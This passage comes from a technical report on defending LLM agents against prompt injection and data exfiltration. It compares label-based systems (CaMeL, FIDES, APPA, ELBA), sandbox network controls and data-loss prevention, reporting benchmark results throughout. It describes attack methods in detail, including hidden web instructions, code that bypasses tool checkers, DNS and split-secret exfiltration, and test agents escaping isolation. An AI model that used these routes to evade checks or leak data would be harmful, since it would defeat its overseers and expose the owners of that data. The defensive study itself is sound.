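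The design was tested with five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

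These tests covered only the hijacking of an agent's plan. Multi-CaMeL's design allows it to carry confidentiality labels between agents, but this ability remains untested because Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off all rules about who may receive which data. The pump maker would depend on that ability. If its database agent passed "Eastmere" to a web agent as a variable, the label would have to arrive with the name, and the web agent would have to refuse to search for the name.

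### Who writes the labels

All these systems rely on somebody labelling the data at its source. Agents commonly reach tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The protocol has no field for security labels, but developers can attach extra information to each call and result, and Microsoft uses this to send labels in both directions. A label can cover a whole result or a single field, and can list who may read the data. A server can also publish the policy for each of its tools. Software that doesn't recognise the labels ignores them, so existing agents keep working.

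Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's own server. Content from a public repository is labeled public and untrusted, and content from a private one is labeled private and trusted. The labels come from a setting GitHub already stores, so nobody has to mark individual files. They are also crude, because a stranger's bug report is labeled trusted if an employee pastes it into a private repository.

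Most other servers provide no labels. For these, Microsoft has published a gateway that sits between the agent and the server and adds them. Somebody has to describe the format of each tool's results, write a short function that computes their labels, and choose or write a policy. A quicker option is to infer labels from the descriptions that developers already give their tools:

| What the developer has declared | What the software infers |
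|---|---|
| The tool only reads, and only from a closed system | Always allow the call |
| The tool only reads, but contacts the outside world | Allow the call only if all its arguments are public; label the result untrusted |
| The tool requires a login | Label the result private |
| The tool can destroy data | Ask the user |

The pump maker's web search falls in the second row, so the software would block it once the context was internal. The inference can be no more accurate than the developer's description.

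Ntousakis (2026) argues in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* that labelling data in detail is hard to do at scale, and presents a simpler system called SAMOS. A developer or administrator labels each tool instead of each piece of data. Each tool has two labels, which can be either high or low. One records whether the tool reads from confidential sources, and the other whether it writes to confidential destinations. A gateway handles every call and tracks the level of the session.

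A tool that can read both public and private repositories does not fit this scheme. Ntousakis suggests changing the tool to report the level of each result, or splitting it into two tools. SAMOS was evaluated only in a case study of the GitHub attack, where it stopped the agent from opening a private repository after the agent had read a public issue. This restriction works like a Chinese Wall, and it would also stop the pump maker's agent from opening the sales database after reading the news.

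Much of this software is still at an early stage. GitHub's labels and the feature in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, are off until a user switches them on. Copilot CLI enforces policies for only some of the tools on GitHub's server and for none on other servers. Microsoft has added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, but its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) marks FIDES as experimental. A common format for labels in the Model Context Protocol is still a proposal that Microsoft intends to take to the protocol's community.

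### When a label is wrong or missing

The checker enforces whatever labels it receives, so a label that is too strict blocks legitimate work, while one that is too permissive lets internal data leave the network or untrusted instructions influence the agent.

| Error | What follows for the briefing |
|---|---|
| The sales database has the label public | The search for Eastmere passes every check |
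| The last annual report has the label internal | The agent loses the web after reading figures that are already published |
| A news site has the label trusted | A hidden instruction on it can trigger a price change |
| The price list has the label untrusted | After reading the price list, the agent may not take consequential actions |

Analysts will soon complain about labeling errors that block their work, but errors that let data out cause no complaints. A company that corrects labels only when staff object will therefore gradually make them too loose.

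A missing label can be as harmful as a wrong one. Agent Framework treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, the least restrictive combination. If the pump maker connected its sales database without labelling it, the agent could send customer names to a search engine even with every policy switched on. Microsoft lists this as a known limitation and is considering whether to treat unlabelled tools as untrusted. That change would guard against hidden instructions, but the database would still count as public. The pump maker would also need unlabelled tools to count as internal, but then the agent would lose web access after each call to one.

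Labels can also become outdated. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. If the pump maker had classed such a tool as internal, the checker would keep approving calls to it, and each call would send sales data out of the network.

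## How can an agent that has read internal data still finish work outside?

The pump maker's rules prevent the leak, but they also keep the agent from finishing the briefing, because one query to the sales database puts an internal label on every later web search. This build-up of restrictive labels is called over-tainting, or label creep.

Costa and colleagues measured how label checks affect task completion on the AgentDojo benchmark, using GPT-4o and no attacker. With the checks on, an ordinary agent's share of completed tasks fell from 75% to 37% in the workspace suite and from 93% to 20% in the Slack suite, which simulates workplace chat. Many of the benchmark's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment.

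Splitting the work among several agents helps a little. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of agents on random task graphs, without a language model, and counted the tool calls that ended up with a sensitive label. Labels spread less when agents that needed each other's results could exchange them directly. In tasks where 4 of the 20 calls introduced sensitive data, routing everything through a coordinator raised the share of sensitive calls by about five percentage points. Larger teams also contained labels better, but a fully connected team of 20 has 190 links to monitor, compared with 10 for a team of five. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the spread too. No layout stopped the spread entirely, and the paper concludes that such systems also need declassification.

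Xu and colleagues removed half of an agent's unnecessary labels by estimating which inputs the model used, but their method had misses in 3.9% of episodes. The other remedies either keep internal data away from the model that plans the work or deliberately release a small part of that data.

### Hiding results from the planner

CaMeL uses two models, following the dual-model pattern Willison proposed in 2023. A quarantined model without tools reads untrusted content and the planner never does, so instructions hidden in that content cannot trigger a tool call.

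FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, hides a result only when showing it would restrict the agent:

1. A tool returns a result, and the software compares its label with the context's label.
2. If the result would make the context's label stricter, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only a name, such as #sales_0.
3. The planner can use that name as an argument in a later call. The software fills in the content just before the call and checks the content's own label against the policy.
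4. The planner can send a variable and a question to the quarantined model. The answer goes into a new variable that keeps the labels of everything the model read, so the model cannot "launder" data, as Girrens and Wang put it.
5. The planner can also open a variable and read it. The context then takes on the variable's label.

The decision to make a tool call and the data it carries can now have different labels. For example, a policy for chat messages can require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but let the text come from a web page.

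In the briefing, the agent could work as follows if the software hid internal data as well as untrusted data.

| Proposed call | What happens |
|---|---|
| Query the sales database | The result goes into #sales_0, and the context stays public |
| Ask the quarantined model which product line in #sales_0 fell most | The answer goes into #answer_0, with an internal label |
| Search the web for #answer_0 | Refused, because the search text is internal |
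| Search the web for "submersible pump market" | Allowed, because the planner has seen no sales data |
| Search for the other product lines and countries | Allowed; the results go into variables because they are untrusted |
| Ask the quarantined model to write the briefing from #sales_0 and the news | The draft goes into #draft_0, internal and untrusted |
| Save #draft_0 to the managers' folder | Allowed, if the company does not class saving as consequential |

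The five-rule policy would have blocked the search for "submersible pump market" after the database query. Here the search is safe, because the planner would have written the same search whatever the figures were. But the planner still can't see the figures, so it has to research all 48 combinations of product line and country and leave the quarantined model to pick out the relevant news. A hostile page can also distort the draft. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email with an instruction for the quarantined model to write an empty summary.

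In FIDES, the planner can require the quarantined model to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no or one item from a list, and the label then records that form. A policy may restrict such an answer less because it can carry so little information. If the quarantined model named one of the 48 combinations, the planner would receive at most log₂ 48 ≈ 5.6 bits of information about the sales figures, and it could then search for the right news. Those bits would also reach the search engine, so somebody has to decide that the disclosure is acceptable to the company.

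CaMeL fixes the plan in advance as a complete program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy checks those tags before each call. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) say the main difference is that the FIDES planner can read a variable and change its plan, but doing so places stricter restrictions on its context.

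A CaMeL program can still contain conditions. The pump maker's planner could write "for each product line whose orders fell by more than a tenth, search for news about it" without having seen any orders. The interpreter should refuse the search because whether it happens depends on internal data. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes CaMeL similarly blocking an email that depends on an account balance, but also shows that a program like Fenton's gets past the check.

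### What hiding achieved in tests

| AgentDojo suite | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

These are completion rates with GPT-4o and no attack. Averaged over the four suites, the checks lowered the ordinary agent's completion rate by 42 percentage points, and hiding recovered 8 of those points. Travel is the exception. The policy lets many travel tools run after the agent has read untrusted text, so the checks didn't lower the ordinary agent's rate there, while GPT-4o's poor handling of variables lowered the rate for FIDES. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points.

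No injections succeeded against either agent with the checks on. Without them, 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, whose planner sometimes opened a variable and read the instruction hidden in it.

GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, and later models may plan better with variables. A more serious limit for the pump maker is that Costa and colleagues hid data only when it was less trusted than the context. The sales database is trusted, so the tested version would have put the figures into the context, and the agent would have lost web access. The automatic hiding in Agent Framework has the same limit because Microsoft designed it for untrusted results. The general method also covers confidential data, but these results are little evidence of how well it prevents exfiltration on its own.

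CaMeL also completes fewer tasks with its policy checks on. Garby and colleagues report that the checks halved its completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They built their own agent on a small programming language whose security they proved in Lean. With enforcement always on, it roughly matched CaMeL running without checks. Attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs that included one.

### A disposable branch that takes the taint

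A quarantined model without tools cannot query a second database when the first answer raises a question. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) instead lets an ordinary agent start a temporary copy of itself. The copy reads the sensitive material and returns a short answer, and the software then discards the copy.

APPA (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra) checks each tool call twice. Before the call, it works out what label the context would have with the result added, and checks that label against the policy. After the call, it examines the result before the agent sees it, because the result may not match the tool's description.

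Some tools read and send data in one call, so the first check has to account for data the tool has not yet read. In one of the test workflows, the tool share_legal_packet reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside address. A checker that examines only the current context finds nothing confidential and approves the call. It receives the ledger's label only after the email has been sent. APPA adds the label in advance and refuses the call before the tool reads anything.

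The first check also warns the agent when a call would restrict it. In the briefing, APPA would point out that the database query cuts the permitted readers from everybody to 13 people. The agent can accept this, or it can use a branch:

1. The agent fixes the form of the answer before anyone reads the data, for instance one of six product lines and one of eight countries. APPA accepts forms such as yes or no, bounded numbers and closed lists, but no free text.
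2. The branch starts with a copy of the agent's context and its label. It queries the database, becomes internal and picks a product line and a country.
3. The software checks that the answer fits the form, passes it back and throws away the rest of the branch's context.
4. The agent searches the web for news about that product line in that country.
5. The agent then queries the database itself and writes the briefing. It loses the web at this point but no longer needs it.

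The branch solves the briefing's ordering problem, because the agent can consult the data early and read it in full later. The branch works only if the company has authorised that form of answer for release. Kravchenko and colleagues state that checking an answer's form does not make it public or true. Without an authorisation, the answer keeps its internal label, and the agent loses web access as soon as it accepts it. Discarding a branch also does not undo its actions, such as deleting a file.

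When APPA refuses a call, it lists the steps that could make the call permissible. Reading more data is never one of them, since labels only get stricter. The agent may be able to complete a missing prerequisite, have an approved program redact the data, obtain permission for that one call, or move a restrictive read into a branch.

Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 test episodes on two benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. AgentThreatBench has 24 tasks based on a public list of agent risks. Bench-Corp has 20 corporate workflows designed to stress-test cumulative labels and recovery from refusals. In half the episodes, the prompt encouraged the agent to follow instructions it found in data. The table gives the range across models and prompts.

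| Defence | AgentThreatBench: tasks completed | Attacks succeeded | Bench-Corp: tasks completed | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPA | 64–77% | 0% | 87–91% | 0% |
| FIDES, label checks only | 56–74% | 0–31% | 36–45% | 26–35% |
| FIDES, with hiding and quarantine | 24–74% | 0–25% | 36–46% | 27–35% |

APPA enforced its rules in 1,320 of the episodes. It lowered task completion only slightly on Bench-Corp, where agents under permissive settings completed 90% to 92.5% of the tasks. Much of this success depended on recovery through lists of remedies and branches. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell to 35% without the lists and to 56.5% without branches.

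The comparison with FIDES is weaker evidence. The FIDES policies, which Kravchenko and colleagues wrote themselves, lacked several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients and the order of approvals. Much of the gap may therefore come from the policies rather than the designs. The corresponding author also has an email address at Archestra, a company that may have a commercial interest in the result.

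### Sub-agents that keep some of their tools

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses labels to determine which tools a sub-agent keeps. In its system, ELBA, the agent writes its actions as short programs in Haskell, a language whose types show what effects a program can have. A type checker rejects a program with forbidden effects before it runs. For information flow, ELBA uses an existing Haskell library that raises a program's label as it reads data and checks that label before each write.

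The agent can run a sub-agent inside a sealed computation. As the sub-agent reads, its label rises, but the outer agent's label stays the same. The outer agent receives the result as a labelled value, which it can pass on without opening. At the pump maker, a sub-agent that had read the sales database could still query the accounting system and save a draft, but it could not search the web. The quarantined model in FIDES could not query the accounting system, save a draft or search the web.

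Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using models from 2026.

| Model | ELBA, policies on | ELBA, policies off | CaMeL, policies on | CaMeL, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 10 | 18 | 5 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 | 16 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 16 | 5 | 17 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 14 | 4 | 13 |

Twenty-one tasks are too few to compare the systems on a single model, but the pattern held in a larger set of runs with attacks, where ELBA completed 40 to 52 of 105 tasks with policies on and CaMeL completed 22 to 30. ELBA took about three times as long because it calls the model again whenever new data arrives. Even with better models, policies still prevented ELBA from completing more than two-fifths of the tasks it could otherwise do.

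Both systems resisted every standard attack even with policies off, so this benchmark no longer measures what the policies add. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case by making every sub-agent carry out any injected instruction it read. Up to 42% of the injections then succeeded with policies off, depending on the model, and none succeeded with policies on. These policies also block web requests once the agent has read sensitive data, so ELBA would block a briefing search guided by the sales figures unless someone released the figures.

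### Planning that runs into fewer blocks

An agent that can't see the policy triggers blocks it could have avoided. Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built Prudentia on top of FIDES to reduce these blocks. Prudentia shows the planner the policy for each tool and the current label of its context. Before the planner opens a variable, it must explain why it needs the content and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

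The planner can also ask a person to endorse a piece of untrusted data. Suppose a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which needs a consequential call. Reading the email makes the agent's context untrusted, so a person would have to approve each of the ten calls. If the person endorses the email first, that one decision replaces the ten approvals.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that completion rates alone understate the value of such systems, because the realistic alternative is an agent that asks permission for every consequential action. So they counted the approvals each agent needed on the AgentDojo tasks it completed. These are the results with o3-mini.

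| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

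The pump maker can't expect the same reduction in approval requests. The tested policy used robust declassification, which allows data to be released whenever the context is trusted, so it would not have stopped the search for Eastmere. Under a stricter policy that always checks the recipients, each search based on the figures would need its own approval. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately gave Prudentia no confidentiality counterpart to endorsement, because whether private data may leave depends on the situation.

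### Releasing one thing, once

Permissions are safest when they are narrow. In APPA, a permission applies to one call exactly as the software will send it, and the agent cannot reuse it or change the recipient. The context keeps its label after the call, so the next search needs a new permission.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) ties a release to even more details: the agent process that requested it, the recipient, the content, and the versions and labels of the source data. If someone updated the sales table between the approval and the call, the release would no longer match the approval. An approval cannot replace a missing permission, and data keeps its label when it passes to another agent. Zhang tested the system with a real model in only 42 runs. The system cannot stop an approved recipient from forwarding what it receives.

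Redaction leaves less to approve. *MNC* (2026) describes a system that selects the least risky form of private data that still serves the task and releases it to a named recipient for a stated purpose. For example, a scheduling agent may know when its user is free and why, but a colleague arranging a meeting needs only the times. If no form is both safe and useful, the system hands the work to a private agent, asks the user or sends nothing.

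A language model that redacts data can make mistakes, or an attacker can manipulate it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore lets the model propose a release but not grant it. Ordinary code checks the proposal and issues a narrow value for one field, which can be a time interval or a file path, for example, but not free text.

For the briefing, such a program could build each search from an approved list of pump categories and countries and discard everything else the model wrote. The search "Eastmere Water pump orders down 31% reason" would become "water pumps" plus a country. This removes the customer's name and the percentage, but the choice of topic still depends on the sales figures.

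Garby and colleagues add that a release should be a visible instruction in the agent's program. They criticise FIDES for its leniency towards short answers, because an auditor reviewing a finished run cannot tell an intended release from a leak that happened to fit the permitted form.

### What people approve when an agent asks

Most of these designs ask a person to decide when the rules don't give an answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, although they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so the company ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment, with one prompt in each session replaced by a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from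 about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published these figures to explain why it was making that reviewer the default, and the study covered coding commands, not releases of data. Still, other sources describe the same habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command whose effect was hard to understand. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping the review when short of time.

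An attentive reviewer may also lack the facts needed to judge a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, and the prompt doesn't show where the contents came from.

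Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Every volunteer judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
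| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence or two | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the last version told the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from supplying more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the data are also compatible with no difference. When violations ran through several intermediate files, the last two versions did equally badly, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, a far higher share than an office worker would see, so reviewers at work are likely to be less alert.

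The pump maker should therefore ask for permission rarely, and show where the data came from when it does. The system in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) asks only when an agent is about to make a new kind of disclosure, and refuses anything the user has not permitted.

### Who should be able to authorise a release

That system protects a user's own payment details and email, so the user is the right person to ask. But the sales figures belong to the company, and the analyst who wants the briefing finished is a poor judge of whether they may leave the internal network. The analyst may be in a hurry or about to join a competitor. The model cannot make this decision either, because its request may come from instructions on a web page.

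Whoever is responsible for the data, here the sales director, should have this authority. The director could approve a list of search topics in advance, and a program could then build routine searches from that list without further approval. For anything else, the director would see the exact search text, the figures it is based on and the recipient. APPA supports this by setting a limit in advance on what each approver may permit, and it can require several approvers for one call. The pump maker could set these limits so that nobody could approve the release of customer names and prices.

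An automatic reviewer can screen requests before they reach the director. Anthropic's reviewer did far better than tired testers but still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, which is too many for it to make the final decision about the customer list.

The company would also have to change its rules, which forbid sending out anything the agent works out from the unpublished totals, including a search topic chosen because sales fell. If the company keeps this rule, the agent can still search for all 48 combinations every quarter, whatever the figures are. This is a modest amount of work for an agent and reveals nothing about sales, but it covers only causes that somebody thought of beforehand. If orders fell because Eastmere Water had run out of money, 48 searches about pump markets might miss it.

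## What must the network itself enforce?

The rules so far act on tool calls, so they protect data only if every outside contact passes through the checker. An agent that can write and run code may bypass it.

Suppose the pump maker adds a tool that runs Python so the agent can draw charts for the briefing. The agent reads the sales table and writes a script that draws a chart and also opens a web address containing "Eastmere". The checker detects only a call to an approved chart tool. When the script runs, it opens its own connection, and the labels have no effect on that connection because they exist only in the agent software.

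Inspecting a script before it runs gives limited protection. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code applies permission rules to a command's text before it runs, whereas the operating system restricts the running process and every process it starts. The operating system's limits hold even if a command does more than its name suggests. A dual-zone network needs such limits on all the code an agent can run, so that data can leave only through components the agent cannot alter.

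### A closed path out

SplitBench is a useful worked example, although its purpose is different. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, built it to grade coding agents that may try to cheat, for instance by looking up the answers. Each agent works in a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted code. The network around the sandbox works as follows:

1. The sandbox has no direct route to any other network. It has at most two ways out, a relay for requests to the model's provider and a proxy for websites. If a task needs no websites, there is no proxy either.
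2. Each task comes with a list of permitted domains, and the proxy refuses all others.
3. The proxy also refuses a permitted name if it leads to an internal address, or if the encrypted connection names a different server.
4. The relay adds the key for the model provider to each request, so the agent never holds the key.
5. Firewall rules stop the relay and the proxy from reaching private addresses or the machine they run on, even if an attacker takes them over.

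Most importantly, the network must give the agent no direct route to the internet. Programs usually find a proxy through a setting, but Anthropic warns in its secure deployment guide that some programs ignore the setting and try to connect directly. Without a direct route, those connections fail. The guide describes a container with its networking switched off, whose only link to the outside is a local channel to the proxy.

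Name lookups need the same control. Before a computer connects to a website, it queries a name server for the site's numerical address, and the query can reach a server run by the domain's owner. If a script looked up "eastmere-down-31" as part of an attacker's domain, the attacker would receive those words even if a firewall blocked the connection that followed. Lookups fail inside Anthropic's container, so the proxy has to make them. It should check the list before it looks up a name, then connect only to the address it has checked, because the domain's owner can change the address at any time.

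The proxy that guards the way out should also block internal addresses, because it can often reach internal systems itself and would fetch their pages on the agent's behalf. If the pump maker's agent opened the sales dashboard through its web tool, the figures would get the public, untrusted label given to web pages, and the session would still count as clean. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, recommend blocking private address ranges, internal names, administrative services and the addresses a machine uses to contact itself. They also recommend blocking cloud metadata addresses, where a rented server can look up its own configuration and often temporary credentials.

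The proxy has to enforce the list of permitted addresses, because a model may not. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian gave a ticket-sales assistant such a list in its instructions and told it to refuse everything else. They then planted a customer review claiming that the list now included an internal address with user records. Llama 3.3 fetched the records in all ten trials, while six other models never did.

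Keeping credentials outside the sandbox prevents the agent from leaking them or using them elsewhere, but the agent can still misuse the access they give. For example, if the proxy adds a password to every request for the customer database, the agent can request the whole database.

### Connecting the path to the policy

Under the five-rule policy, a session loses web access once it has read confidential data, so a fixed list of destinations is not enough. The checker must be able to close the proxy's route at that moment. It must also cut open connections, because a script the agent started during its web research could otherwise keep sending data after the database query.

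Default settings can also let commands run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox permits no domains at first and asks the user about each new one. If the sandbox cannot start, however, the software shows a warning and runs commands without it. A command that fails inside the sandbox may run again outside it if the user approves, and testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. An administrator can turn off both behaviours, but developers can still add to the list of commands that run unsandboxed. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so the agent's other tools need their own restrictions.

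Some evidence suggests that a closed path has little effect on coding agents' speed or success. Houlamy and colleagues tested two agents with and without SplitBench. The median time per task was 157 seconds with it and 152 without it for one agent, and 280 and 279 seconds for the other. Both agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it. These results may not apply to the briefing, which needs many websites, because coding tasks need few.

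There is less evidence on security. Houlamy and colleagues ran 360 attacks on SplitBench's grading and found no flaw in the framework itself, but they told the attacking model not to target the relay, the proxy or the container, because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped it from working. They reviewed the code of those parts instead. The network design is sensible, but nobody has reported how well it withstands a capable agent trying to get through it.

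### When agents under test reached the internet

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal security tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous agent system gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, and stresses that the institute had given them internet access on purpose. The news site CyberScoop reports that a misconfiguration at the testing firm Irregular let OpenAI models reach the public internet, where they exploited a real domain.

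Only OpenAI's case involved agents getting past a barrier meant to keep them in. At AISI and Irregular, agents could already reach the internet, by decision or by mistake. AISI now requires a justification for internet access in these tests instead of granting it by default, and the pump maker should likewise require one for each new destination.

OpenAI's case also shows the limits of any list of rules. Houlamy and colleagues assume that an agent can't break out of its container, and acknowledge that one that did would defeat every boundary SplitBench sets up. Containers share the core of their host machine's operating system, so a flaw in that core can let an agent out. A virtual machine runs its own core and gives stronger separation, though Anthropic notes that its security depends on the software that manages it.

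### Permitted destinations can still receive data

The pump maker has to put a search engine on its allowlist, because the agent can't research the market without one. The proxy will then let the Eastmere search through, because it checks only a connection's destination, not its contents.

The main weakness of destination lists is that, as Houlamy and colleagues point out, a permitted domain gives access to everything the service offers, when the task may need only one operation. Docker, which makes container software, gives the example of github.com, where an agent allowed to read code may also be able to post data that other people can read. A short list of narrow services is therefore much safer than a list with one large site that accepts content from the public.

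Most web traffic is encrypted between the program and the website, so an ordinary proxy sees only the name of the host. The program making the request supplies that name, and Anthropic warns that code in its sandbox may be able to use a permitted name to reach a different host.

A company can make the proxy decrypt each request, inspect it and re-encrypt it before sending it on. The proxy can then allow particular requests, such as reading from one repository, and refuse others to the same site. The company has to install the proxy's certificate in every sandbox. The proxy also becomes a valuable target for attackers because it handles all the agent's traffic in readable form.

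For the briefing, the pump maker could remove the search engine from the sandbox's allowlist and provide search as a tool that runs outside the sandbox. The checker would then receive the exact words of each query and their label, and no script could reach the search engine directly. This setup needs both network rules and labels, because the network rules force data to leave through tools the checker controls, and the checker uses the labels to decide what those tools may send.

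### Looking for secrets in the traffic

A proxy that can read requests can also search them for confidential material. Products that do this are called data-loss prevention (DLP) tools. They monitor email, web traffic, cloud storage and employees' computers for data the company has classed as sensitive, and raise an alarm or block the transfer when they find it.

DLP has had modest results in practice. The Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 433 IT and security professionals. Among those whose organisations had lost data, only 16% said DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* reports that the product caught the leak afterwards in just over a third of incidents. Respondents named generative AI as an exfiltration risk more often than any other channel, but only 29% could routinely report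 what sensitive data had gone to AI tools in the past 30 days.

These figures are self-reported, not measured detection rates. A blocked transfer causes little damage, so the most significant incident is likely to be one that DLP failed to stop, and the 16% probably understates how often the products work. The survey's sponsor, Jazz, sells a competing kind of DLP and benefits from a poor result for the existing kind. The survey covers data loss in general and provides little information about agents.

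Agents are likely to be harder for DLP to handle, however. Andrew Bales, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that DLP developed around people who download a file and send it to somebody. An agent can connect straight to a data source and pass on what it finds without handling a file. It also rewords what it reads, which gets data past simple text filters.

Content inspection is still useful as a second check, because it can catch a card number or an unaltered row of the customer table when somebody has mislabelled the source. It cannot replace the labels, which also cover searches that contain no sales data.

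### Measuring what leaves

Many safety tests judge an agent by its final answer. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared the agent's answer with its network traffic in *Silent Egress*. They put a secret, such as an API key, in the context of a small model (Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters) and asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside address. The researchers ran the attacker's server and recorded every request it received, so they could detect a leak without relying on what the agent wrote.

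The hidden instruction appeared in the page's title, its description for search engines, its body or the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through a chain of redirects. The instruction asked for the secret either in one request or split across four. Lan and colleagues ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs (88%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the user received a harmless summary with no sign of the leak. In 120 further runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the server. An evaluator who read only the answers would have missed nearly all the leaks, but the server's log recorded every leak and had no false alarms.

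Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the server in 238 of the 240 runs with a single request, but in only 185 of the 240 with a split secret. Splitting also reduced the share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable sensitive data, from 96.7% to 26.3%. The exact size of this drop is doubtful because the paper reports 15.8% for the first three requests of a split secret together, and under its own definition that figure can't be lower than the one for the first request alone.

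Lan and colleagues also tried several defences on one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Agent tried to contact the attacker | Request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction never to obey web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
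| Filter for suspicious web addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

The contrast between instructing the model and restricting the network is convincing, but the zeros overstate how well the network defences work. Lan and colleagues chose an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the list of allowed domains, so the list was almost certain to block it. The filter for suspicious addresses blocks any path containing "collect", which appears in the paper's own example attack. The last two rows are hard to interpret, because a filter that acts after the model has written a request should not change how often the model tries.

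The 88% figure doesn't indicate how current products would perform either, because the model is small and old, the secret was in plain view, and the agent's instructions were minimal. In the AgentLAB tests, by comparison, a single injected message never succeeded against Claude 4.5.

The method applies to other systems better than the numbers do. The pump maker could add invented customers to a test copy of its sales database, run the briefing many times and search the proxy's log for those customers' names. The proxy would have to decrypt the requests and record them in full. A search for exact names would miss paraphrases, but it would find leaks that don't appear in the briefing or in the agent's own account of its work.

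### The model's provider is a recipient too

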